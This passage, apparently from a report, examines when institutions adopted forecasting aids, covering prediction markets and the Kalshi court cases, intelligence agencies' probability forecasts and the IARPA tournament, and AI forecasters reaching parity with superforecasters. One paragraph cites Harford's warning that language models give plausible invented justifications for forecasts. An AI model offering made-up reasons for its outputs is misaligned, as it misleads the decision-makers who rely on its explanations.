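The University of Iowa opened the first modern prediction market in 1988, for that year's presidential election. People trade in the Iowa Electronic Markets with up to $500 each of real money, and some contracts pay according to a candidate's share of the vote. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the market's prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the vote.

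Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that comparing the market with raw polls was unfair, because a poll measures how people would vote today and early leads usually shrink. When they discounted the leads by the usual amount, using the same five elections, forecasts from polls beat the market. The objection is a good one, since a competent forecaster would not have treated raw polls as forecasts. This leaves 1988 as a sound demonstration date, but the parity date for elections is still in dispute.

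Inside companies, prediction markets competed against weaker forecasts. In the late 1990s Kay-Yut Chen of Hewlett-Packard and Charles Plott of the California Institute of Technology let small groups of employees trade on the company's future sales, mostly of printers. Eight of the markets covered sales for which the company also had an official forecast, and the market came closer in six. *Prediction Markets* (2026), a guide to company markets from the trading firm Keyrock, presents this as beating the official forecasts 75% of the time. The figure is correct, but if the market and the official forecast had been equally likely to come closer, the market would still have won at least six of eight comparisons about one time in seven.

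*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) provides the best evidence from companies. It analyses markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, which an earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies as Koch Industries. Google's employees traded with play money that they could exchange for raffle tickets. The conditions looked poor for accurate prices, because there were few traders, the rewards were small, and people might want to make their own projects look good.

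The markets' prices were fairly accurate. Contracts priced at 30 cents should pay off about 30% of the time, and they broadly did. The markets improved on the forecasts of the firms' own experts, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%. That is about 13% off the typical error, which is useful but not dramatic. The main fault was that traders at Google overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. More experienced traders bet against this bias, and the errors generally shrank over time.

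### Why companies closed accurate markets

According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that company markets work well, and Hanson then commented that this depended on what "worked" meant, since the firms had discontinued them.

His explanation is that prediction markets cause problems for managers. Suppose a manager has promised the board a June launch and traders in a staff market put the chance of meeting that date at 10%. If the project is late, the manager can no longer say that nobody saw it coming. Managers also use ambitious deadlines to motivate people, which is harder when everyone can see the odds. According to Keyrock, an internal market at Microsoft showed that a software project was in trouble weeks before its management admitted it. Such a disclosure would alarm a director, who could prevent another by not opening more markets.

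This account is plausible, and the Illinois parole board was in a similar position, since it gained little from a better forecast. But the evidence consists mostly of anecdotes from people who wanted the markets to succeed. A more mundane explanation, which could also be true of the same firm, is that the markets cost more than they were worth. If fifty employees each spend ten minutes a week trading, at $60 an hour, the company pays about $26,000 a year, not counting the time of the people who write the questions and settle disputes about the answers. A 13% smaller error in forecasts of weekly car sales may not be worth that, particularly if no decision depends on them.

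Some firms returned to prediction markets. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) for the lending company Upstart. When they published the report, they noted that Google had started a new internal market after they wrote it. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the overall record of company markets as mixed.

### The Pentagon's market

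In 2003 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson helped design the market, which had so many possible questions that an ordinary exchange could not have found buyers and sellers for them all.

The Policy Analysis Market's website showed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. John Poindexter, the official responsible for it, resigned within weeks.

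The senators objected that betting on murder is grotesque, however good the forecasts, and that terrorists might profit from their own attacks. The second worry is reasonable for a large anonymous market, but the stakes in this one were to be very small, and a terrorist could have made more money by selling airline shares. Hanson later examined the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favorable to the project, though he was hardly neutral. Nobody ever placed a bet on the market, so it has no accuracy record. Seven years later the American intelligence agencies opened an internal market of their own, out of public view.

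### From Iowa's letters to the Supreme Court's door

American law treats many contracts on future events as derivatives, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. In 1992 and 1993, CFTC staff sent the University of Iowa letters promising not to recommend action against its markets, provided they stayed academic, non-profit and small. A similar letter in 2014 allowed PredictIt, a political market run with a New Zealand university. These letters let researchers gather evidence, but companies could not rely on them to run commercial markets.

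In 2010 Congress allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to ban contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or crime if it found them contrary to the public interest. Kalshi, an exchange the commission had licensed in 2020, asked to list contracts on which party would control Congress. The commission refused in 2023, and Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so the commission could not ban them on those grounds. She did not rule on whether they were contrary to the public interest. The commission dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president (Mayer Brown, 2026).

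By then Kalshi had begun to list sport. Gambling is a matter for the states, and many of them object that Kalshi is a bookmaker without a licence. Kalshi answers that its contracts are "swaps", a kind of derivative that only the federal commission may regulate. Three federal appeals courts had ruled by the autumn of 2026:

| Court | Date | States | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | April 2026 | New Jersey | 2–1 for Kalshi |
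| Ninth Circuit | 28 August 2026 | Nevada | unanimous for the state |
| Sixth Circuit | 25 September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 for the states |

The Third Circuit thought federal law probably overrides state gambling law for Kalshi's sports contracts, according to Finance Magnates' *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi's Sports Contracts*. The Ninth Circuit found that Kalshi was unlikely to show that the contracts are swaps, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Sixth Circuit went further and held that they are not swaps and that federal law would not protect them even if they were, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*.

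Late in October Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions before the Supreme Court on 9 November and thought the Court would have to step in. Utah has since moved to dismiss the charges.

The commission is writing rules that favour the exchanges' view of the law. In October it excluded licensed bookmakers from the definition of a swap and proposed to include event contracts in it (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). On 4 December it approved a final rule on how it will judge contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction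 markets*, 2026). A Supreme Court decision on what counts as a swap could still undo much of this.

### Was demand weak?

Prediction market trading reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, 58% more than in September and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The figure comes from the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Kalshi, and was reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). It is notional volume, which counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, even one bought for five cents, so the amount that changed hands was smaller.

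Most of the trading is on Kalshi and Polymarket, a rival that runs on cryptocurrency. The newsletter writer Dustin Gouker said of sport in Fortune (2026), "Right now it is the industry." The magazine's April figures put sport at about 85% of Kalshi's volume. On the first full weekend of the American football season, Kalshi handled nearly $5 billion, 61% of it on combinations, which are bets that pay only if several results all occur (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*).

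This growth tests an argument that Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish made in the magazine Works in Progress in May 2024, just before it started. They attributed the small size of prediction markets more to a lack of demand than to regulation, and divided traders into three groups. Savers want their money to grow, but a prediction market only moves it from losers to winners. Gamblers want quick excitement, but most questions that matter to a government take months to settle. Professional traders who profit from knowing more will come only if the other two groups have brought money for them to win.

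The law had been holding back a great deal of demand for prediction markets, at least if sports betting counts. Volume multiplied within two years of the courts and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission easing restrictions. Earlier skeptics underestimated the size of the market, but their account of who would trade has held up much better. The growth came from gamblers, once the exchanges offered bets that settle the same evening. Professionals have also profited, as the skeptics' argument would predict. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports figures that Kalshi gave the New York City Council, which show that individual users in the city lost $52.5 million between January and the start of November 2026, while institutions there made large gains.

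If 15% of October's volume was unrelated to sport, that would be about $18 billion. However, the 15% share comes from one exchange in April, and the non-sport volume includes bets on cryptocurrency prices and on a midterm election that was weeks away. Some questions of public interest now have deep markets, but those that interest only a ministry still don't. Hanson's rule was designed for such questions. With b = 10,000, a sponsor could run a yes-or-no market and lose at most about $6,900. Governments could easily afford that, so these markets are missing mostly because governments don't demand them.

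### Insiders and manipulators

Companies run internal prediction markets to collect inside knowledge, such as an engineer knowing that the software is late. In a public market, trading on inside knowledge takes money from people who had no chance of knowing, and they will stop trading if they expect it. Such a trade may also reveal a secret. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him.

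In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff warned about inside information after an exchange had closed two cases against its own members, one of whom was a candidate who had traded on his own election. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will also have to collect data on who their traders are from 29 January 2027. That should make insiders easier to catch, unless they use a friend's account.

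Manipulation means trading to move the price rather than to profit from it. Piper (2020), in *Why prediction markets are bad at predicting who'll be president*, describes a bettor who spent millions in 2012 to make Mitt Romney's chances look better than they were, and argues that the markets were too small to resist this. Hanson replies that a manipulator benefits everyone else. In the market with b = 100, someone who pushes the price of an event with an even chance from 0.5 to 0.9 pays $160.90 for shares worth $109.90 on average, and so expects to lose $51, which whoever pushes the price back expects to win.

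Other traders can correct a manipulated price only if at least one of them knows it is wrong and has money to bet against it. Manipulators are also hard to recognise at the time. In 2024 a French trader bet so heavily on Donald Trump through Polymarket that many people suspected him of trying to create momentum, but he had paid for his own polls, and he won tens of millions of dollars.

### Use in decisions

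This trading does not show that institutions rely on the prices to make decisions. Television news has come closest, as CNN now cites the markets when discussing elections. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks citing them is better than relying on pundits' guesses, but he no longer expects prediction markets to transform the search for knowledge unless forecasting well also brings prestige.

Central banks could use prediction markets to forecast the economy. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and two co-authors compared Kalshi's prices with established forecasts. Kalshi's forecasts of headline inflation were better than the consensus of professional economists, and its forecasts of unemployment were about as good. On the day before each interest rate decision since 2022, the outcome with the highest price was the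 one that happened. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the Federal Reserve usually signals its decisions in advance and makes only eight a year. Diercks and his co-authors concluded that the prices would be valuable to policymakers, but this doesn't show whether the people who set interest rates give them any weight.

For companies, the parity date could be the late 1990s, based on eight markets at Hewlett-Packard, or 2015, when the study of Google, Ford and the third firm appeared. The institutional lag is therefore between 11 and nearly 30 years so far, and it continues because few firms use markets in their ordinary work. If the more mundane explanation for the closures is right, many of the firms that haven't adopted markets lost little by waiting.

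## Probability forecasts in intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts forecast what other governments and armed groups will do, usually in phrases such as "likely" or "we cannot rule out". In 1951 a senior American analyst found that his colleagues interpreted one such phrase as very different odds. Sixty years later the American agencies paid for two systems that produced numerical probabilities, a forecasting tournament and a classified prediction market. Both forecast well, but analysts rarely used either in their reports.

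### Kent's odds table

In March 1951 the American agencies jointly warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

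Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched words to odds. Their first version had 11 phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five. They also ruled that analysts should not modify the word "possible" and should use it only for events whose odds they could not estimate.

Some analysts liked the chart and others laughed at it. The most determined opponents were colleagues whom Kent called the "poets", one of whom accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and get only a general impression even when an analyst picks each word from a table. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from about the same time, partly supports them. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other phrases. This is a good argument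 against relying on definitions that only analysts know, but not against printing the number beside the word.

Foster soon left, and Kent gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary. Rank was also an obstacle, because no drafter could tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just added was not allowed.

Official scales came later. In the United States, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives analysts seven approved terms for likelihood. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is responsible for analysts' standards, issues a similar "yardstick".

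| Kent, 1964 | United States, 2015 | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
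| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |

Kent would have objected to "realistic possibility", which puts an adjective on the one word he wanted to protect.

### Scoring a probability

Once a forecast is a number, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

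In the November 2026 Senate election in Iowa, forecasters at the company Good Judgment gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, and the price on Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so Good Judgment scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18.

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

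Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, where lower is better. These averages assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. Good Judgment's forecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Ohio, Michigan and Iowa, and all three won. Senate races tend to swing together, so 16 races from one election are too little evidence to judge either by.

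### The IARPA tournament

The company grew out of a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015, its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) asked five research teams to forecast the same events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The teams answered about 500 questions.

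The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Tetlock had spent two decades scoring the predictions of political experts and found them barely better than chance. He and Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and tested what made their forecasts more accurate.

An hour of training made forecasters slightly more accurate. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, reports that untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained forecasters were 41% more accurate. If those figures describe the reduction in error, training removed about 8% of the error untrained forecasters made, which is a good result for one hour. The training taught people to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before.

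Working in teams also improved accuracy, most of all when members took part as equals. A confident member who was wrong could make a team less accurate. Professionals were no more accurate about the regions they specialised in, and people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders.

The largest gains came from how the project combined the forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, and the project put the best of them, whom it called superforecasters, to work together. The project also pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. If several people each hold different evidence for the same conclusion, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than a simple average of their forecasts. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9).

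In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the Good Judgment Project beat the control group in IARPA's forecasting tournament by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. The figures are the winner's own, though IARPA ran the tournament.

### The classified market

In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Analysts traded with points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there.

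Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market with the agencies' ordinary work. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 respected reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, into questions and posted them on the market. Because the reports contained few numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities implied by the text.

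Kent's problem had not gone away. Of 83 forecasts that at least two of these analysts interpreted, there were 22 on which their readings differed by 50 percentage points or more. (The reports came out shortly before the 2015 directive.)

The market's probabilities were more accurate than those that readers took from the reports. The average distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. The market's participants had newer information, but the market's advantage did not grow with the gap between a report and its question, and it persisted when the readers allowed for recent events. Both sources produced too many false alarms. Of 15 events that had a market probability of around 70%, only four happened.

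Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and drew a different conclusion. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading each report. These are the average Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

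Before reading the reports, five analysts working alone matched the prediction market's accuracy. After reading them, they may have beaten it, though the difference could be chance. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, also showed that readers tended to interpret a report in line with their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' forecasts.

His criticism weakens the claim that crowds forecast better than analysts. It matters less to a policymaker, who has to infer a probability from the same prose and is unlikely to do it better than an experienced analyst. Much of the reports' disadvantage probably arose when readers converted the prose into probabilities. If so, printing a number beside each judgement would have reduced that disadvantage without a prediction market.

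The parity date is therefore disputed. If it is 2014, when the last of these reports came out, the institutional lag had already reached ten years by December 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the agencies to adopt crowd forecasting. If Mandel is right, nobody has yet run a fair test.

### Why neither became routine

One official estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. None of the officials interviewed in a later study knew of any report that had used forecasts made with the tournament's methods, although the agencies circulated Good Judgment's training course.

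For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, with a median of 12 years in government. They sorted the answers into five explanations.

Fifteen interviewees described bureaucratic problems. The prediction market had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took it over and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a finished system. Funding ran out in 2020. Individual analysts had no reason to keep the market going, because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior analyst's and recorded who was wrong. One interviewee thought middle managers would be "very apprehensive" about such a record.

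Fourteen people said that decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities, and 12 said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had thought the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no real job to do. Only two people mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of methods they could not follow.

These numbers are a rough guide. Most interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, and the main question, how to make a new project permanent, was likely to draw answers about budgets and sponsors. The figure for distrust may also be too low. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and the researchers counted this as lack of interest. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted to know how the system worked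 or who the forecasters were.

Managers at the car makers and technology firms that closed their prediction markets had much the same reasons to avoid a record of their errors. But the intelligence agencies never weighed their market's cost against its benefits, because no agency was responsible for doing so.

### The analysts' case against a bare number

Some analysts doubted that probability forecasts were useful, which was a better objection than fear of being scored. One told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought that the forecasting tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers asked questions that could be scored instead of the ones policymakers wanted answered.

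The first argument is weak as a general rule. Suppose withdrawing an embassy's staff costs $3 million, and leaving them in place would cost the equivalent of $10 million if fighting broke out. If the chance of fighting is 20%, the expected loss from staying is $2 million, so they should stay. If it is 40%, the expected loss is $4 million, so they should leave. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which such differences in probability changed the decisions of national security professionals.

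The argument that probabilities are of limited use to decision-makers is much stronger. A minister who hears that the chance of a coup is 30% still doesn't know whether the danger comes from unpaid soldiers or a disputed election, which require different remedies. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), an experienced forecaster, concedes that a single probability is often more useful to researchers studying accuracy than to people deciding what to do. Decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances.

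In 37 cases in the market study, a reader moved away from the forecast that a report implied, and in 32 of them the new estimate was closer to the truth. Stastny and Lehner concluded that readers had learned something from the reports' explanations even where the forecasts were poor, and suggested using crowds to forecast what will happen and written analysis to explain why. The cases are few, but they agree with Mandel's finding that the readers did best of all after reading the reports.

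### Cosmic Bazaar and the successors

Britain opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Its users included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, who forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. The Economist described the platform a year later in an article reposted as *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. It contrasted Britain with the United States, where the intelligence agencies no longer had any active forecasting tournaments, though some continued in the Pentagon and elsewhere.

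IARPA had moved on to new research. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined people with statistical models, and its FOCUS programme studied forecasts of what would have happened if events had gone differently. According to fp21, a trial in one agency-sponsored competition found that showing people a model's predictions helped only some of them, and that poor data on some topics led to extreme and unhelpful predictions.

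The winning team became a company, Good Judgment Inc., which sells consulting, training and access to superforecasters, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Its customers include defence and intelligence organisations, so some agencies may now be buying forecasting services they did not keep running in-house.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The longest-running comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. It scores systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the first test, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. A year later, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the experts 0.081, where lower is better, according to the institute's *How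 well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute expected parity in late 2026.

In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind level with superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that by October the best system scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 50. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happen and a 31.1% chance to events that never do.

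The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on other questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Live tournaments avoid this problem. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

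| Season | AI team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals beat every AI program. In an open Metaculus contest the same summer, AI programs held five of the top ten places in late August, including first.

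Much of the remaining dispute is about what ForecastBench measures. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the systems see the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which is close to copying. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a reason to doubt the machines, but independent work supports part of its complaint. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either, so the machines and the superforecasters may perform equally on these questions because both follow the market well.

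A government's own questions often have no market price to copy. The Metaculus results are more encouraging for such questions than those from ForecastBench, but neither tests forecasts made from secret information. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies another gap in conditional forecasts, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers ask such questions whenever they compare options, and the forecasts are harder to score because only one option ever happens.

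### Which obstacles accuracy would remove

Better accuracy addresses the doubts of officials who questioned the forecasts' quality, provided they hear about it. The tournament's results were also good, but half of those interviewed thought too few people had known about them. Experts don't necessarily follow good advice, either. In an experiment that fp21 describes, forecasters received high-quality advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore it, and they ended up less accurate than the amateurs.

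Speed may matter more than accuracy. A panel of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so it can answer only a few questions. This encourages the sort of question that one of the officials interviewed found "interesting, but not immediately relevant". De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An analyst could ask a model about ten versions of a policy in an afternoon, then ask for its reasons. Sound reasons would answer much of the objection to a bare number, but Harford warns that language models, like experts, are good at plausible self-justification. A minister given a correct forecast with an invented explanation could choose the wrong remedy.

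Harford also thinks people lose something when machines do all the forecasting. Tetlock and his colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, and planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen. An agency could keep this benefit by having its analysts forecast before they see the machine's answer, though this would take more time.

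Greater accuracy would not address the most common complaint in the interviews. A better forecaster would threaten the standing of senior specialists more, and its scores would make their errors easier to see. It would also need an office with the money and authority to run it on a classified network. The earlier prediction market closed because it had no such office.

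## What explains the delays

The classified prediction market closed because no office owned it, but other aids came into use late, or too early, for different reasons. The table lists dates for all eight cases, with a separate row for each history when a case has more than one. Question marks indicate uncertain dates or lags.

| | Demonstration | Parity | Routine use | Readiness lag | Institutional lag | Use |
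|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer weather forecasts, United States | 1950 | 1958–1960 | 1955 | 8 to 10 years | −3 to −5 years | advisory |
| Computer weather forecasts, Britain | 1950 | 1965 | 1965 | about 15 years | under 1 year | advisory |
| Machine-learned weather models, ECMWF | 2022 | 2022–2023? | 2025 | 10 to 20 months? | 16 to 26 months? | advisory |
| Abdominal pain program, Leeds | 1971 | 1971? | none | unknown | unknown | advisory |
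| Epic sepsis model, first version | unknown | not shown | from 2018 | unknown | negative | advisory |
| Ottawa ankle rules, Canada and Britain | 1992–1993 | 1994 | by 2001 | 1 to 2 years | up to 7 years | advisory |
| Early warning scores, Britain | 2001 | unknown | by 2003? | unknown | unknown | advisory? |
| Parole scores, Illinois | 1928 | unknown | 1933 | unknown | unknown | advisory |
| Credit scores, United States | 1941 | unknown | late 1950s | unknown | unknown | often binding |
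| Delphi method | 1960s? | 1999? | about 1970 | 30 to 40 years? | about −30 years? | advisory |
| Prediction markets in companies | 1988 | late 1990s to 2015? | none | 10 to 27 years? | 11 to nearly 30 years so far? | advisory |
| Probability forecasts in American intelligence | 2012? | 2014? | none | about 2 years? | 12 years so far? | advisory |

Three of the institutional lags are negative, meaning that institutions adopted the aid before parity. The institutions that adopted an aid after parity did so within about seven years, much sooner than the 17 years usually quoted for medicine or the 45 for whole countries. Those longer figures include time when the technology was not ready. The comparison also makes institutions look somewhat faster than they were, because it leaves out the ankle rules in the United States, France and Spain, where they have no date of routine use, and the aids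 that companies and intelligence agencies have still not adopted.

Seven explanations come up repeatedly in these histories, listed here in rough order of how much of the delay they account for: the aid was not yet better than existing practice, something it needed was missing, nobody with a budget wanted it, its benefit was hard to see, it threatened someone's standing, its users would take the blame for mistakes, and the law stood in the way. The first two explain most of the readiness lags, and the third explains more of the institutional lags than any other.

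### The aid was not yet better

Sceptics were right that weather services had no reason to rely on computer forecasts in 1952, and that hospitals outside Leeds had little reason to buy a diagnosis program that was less accurate than their doctors.

Research comparing formulas with experts can make scepticism about decision aids look less reasonable than it was. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) write in *Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms consistently outperform people. They cite the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, but many of the studies in it found little difference between the two.

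Adoption often did not depend on accuracy. The first sepsis model, the first American computer forecasts and Delphi entered routine use before anyone had shown that they matched the existing method, while companies closed prediction markets that had beaten their own experts. Britain's Meteorological Office also had reasons other than accuracy for wanting automation. Martin-Nielsen quotes a committee report from September 1966, almost a year after the first routine computer forecasts, on the charts of current weather from which a forecast starts. The committee wanted to rely on the computer completely, even though its charts were not always as accurate as conventional ones and there were occasionally serious discrepancies.

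### Missing complements

Economists often use the electric motor to illustrate how a technology can be adopted slowly until its complements are in place. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883, but by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories.

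*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages in the change from steam to electric power. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the long shaft. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine a motor and removed the shafts. Devine (1983) found in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity saved some energy, but that the more important gain was greater output from the same capital and labour.

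The largest gains from electric power came from rebuilding the factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Output per unit of capital and labour in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

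Factory owners had good reason to wait before electrifying. David and Wright attribute the slow pace largely to the cost of replacing steam-era plants that still worked, and the price of power from central stations fell substantially only after 1914–1917. They credit the electric motor with only part of the growth of the 1920s. Employers also changed how they hired and used workers, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David later defended the comparison between electrification and computers against critics who thought the two had little in common.

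MYCIN resembled the early motors, because Stanford's hospital kept its old routine and doctors would have had to leave that routine to get advice. ONCOCIN changed the routine by replacing the paper chart. Weather forecasting lacked simpler things, balloons and a computer, and no reorganisation could have produced a forecast without them.

This explanation fails for the ankle rules. A doctor needs no equipment to press on two ankle bones and ask a patient to walk, yet most American doctors didn't use the rules often. Company markets needed little more than a website and some staff time.

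### Nobody with a budget wanted it

Sweden is the best case for comparing sponsors, because its air force began routine forecasts seven years before its civilian weather service did, on the same computer. Yang reports that the success of the 1954 military exercise influenced the choice of new leaders for the civilian service, who had a higher opinion of computers than their predecessors. Even so, the civilian service took years to start routine forecasts. The air force had an urgent use for the forecasts and could easily afford them.

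In Japan, researchers were willing but lacked money. The Tokyo group was the first to apply single-layer computer models to typhoon tracks, while some of its graduate students worked as tutors to support themselves. By the time Japan's weather agency got the money for a computer in 1959, some of the students were leaving. Yang counts almost a dozen who emigrated to American universities during the 1950s and early 1960s.

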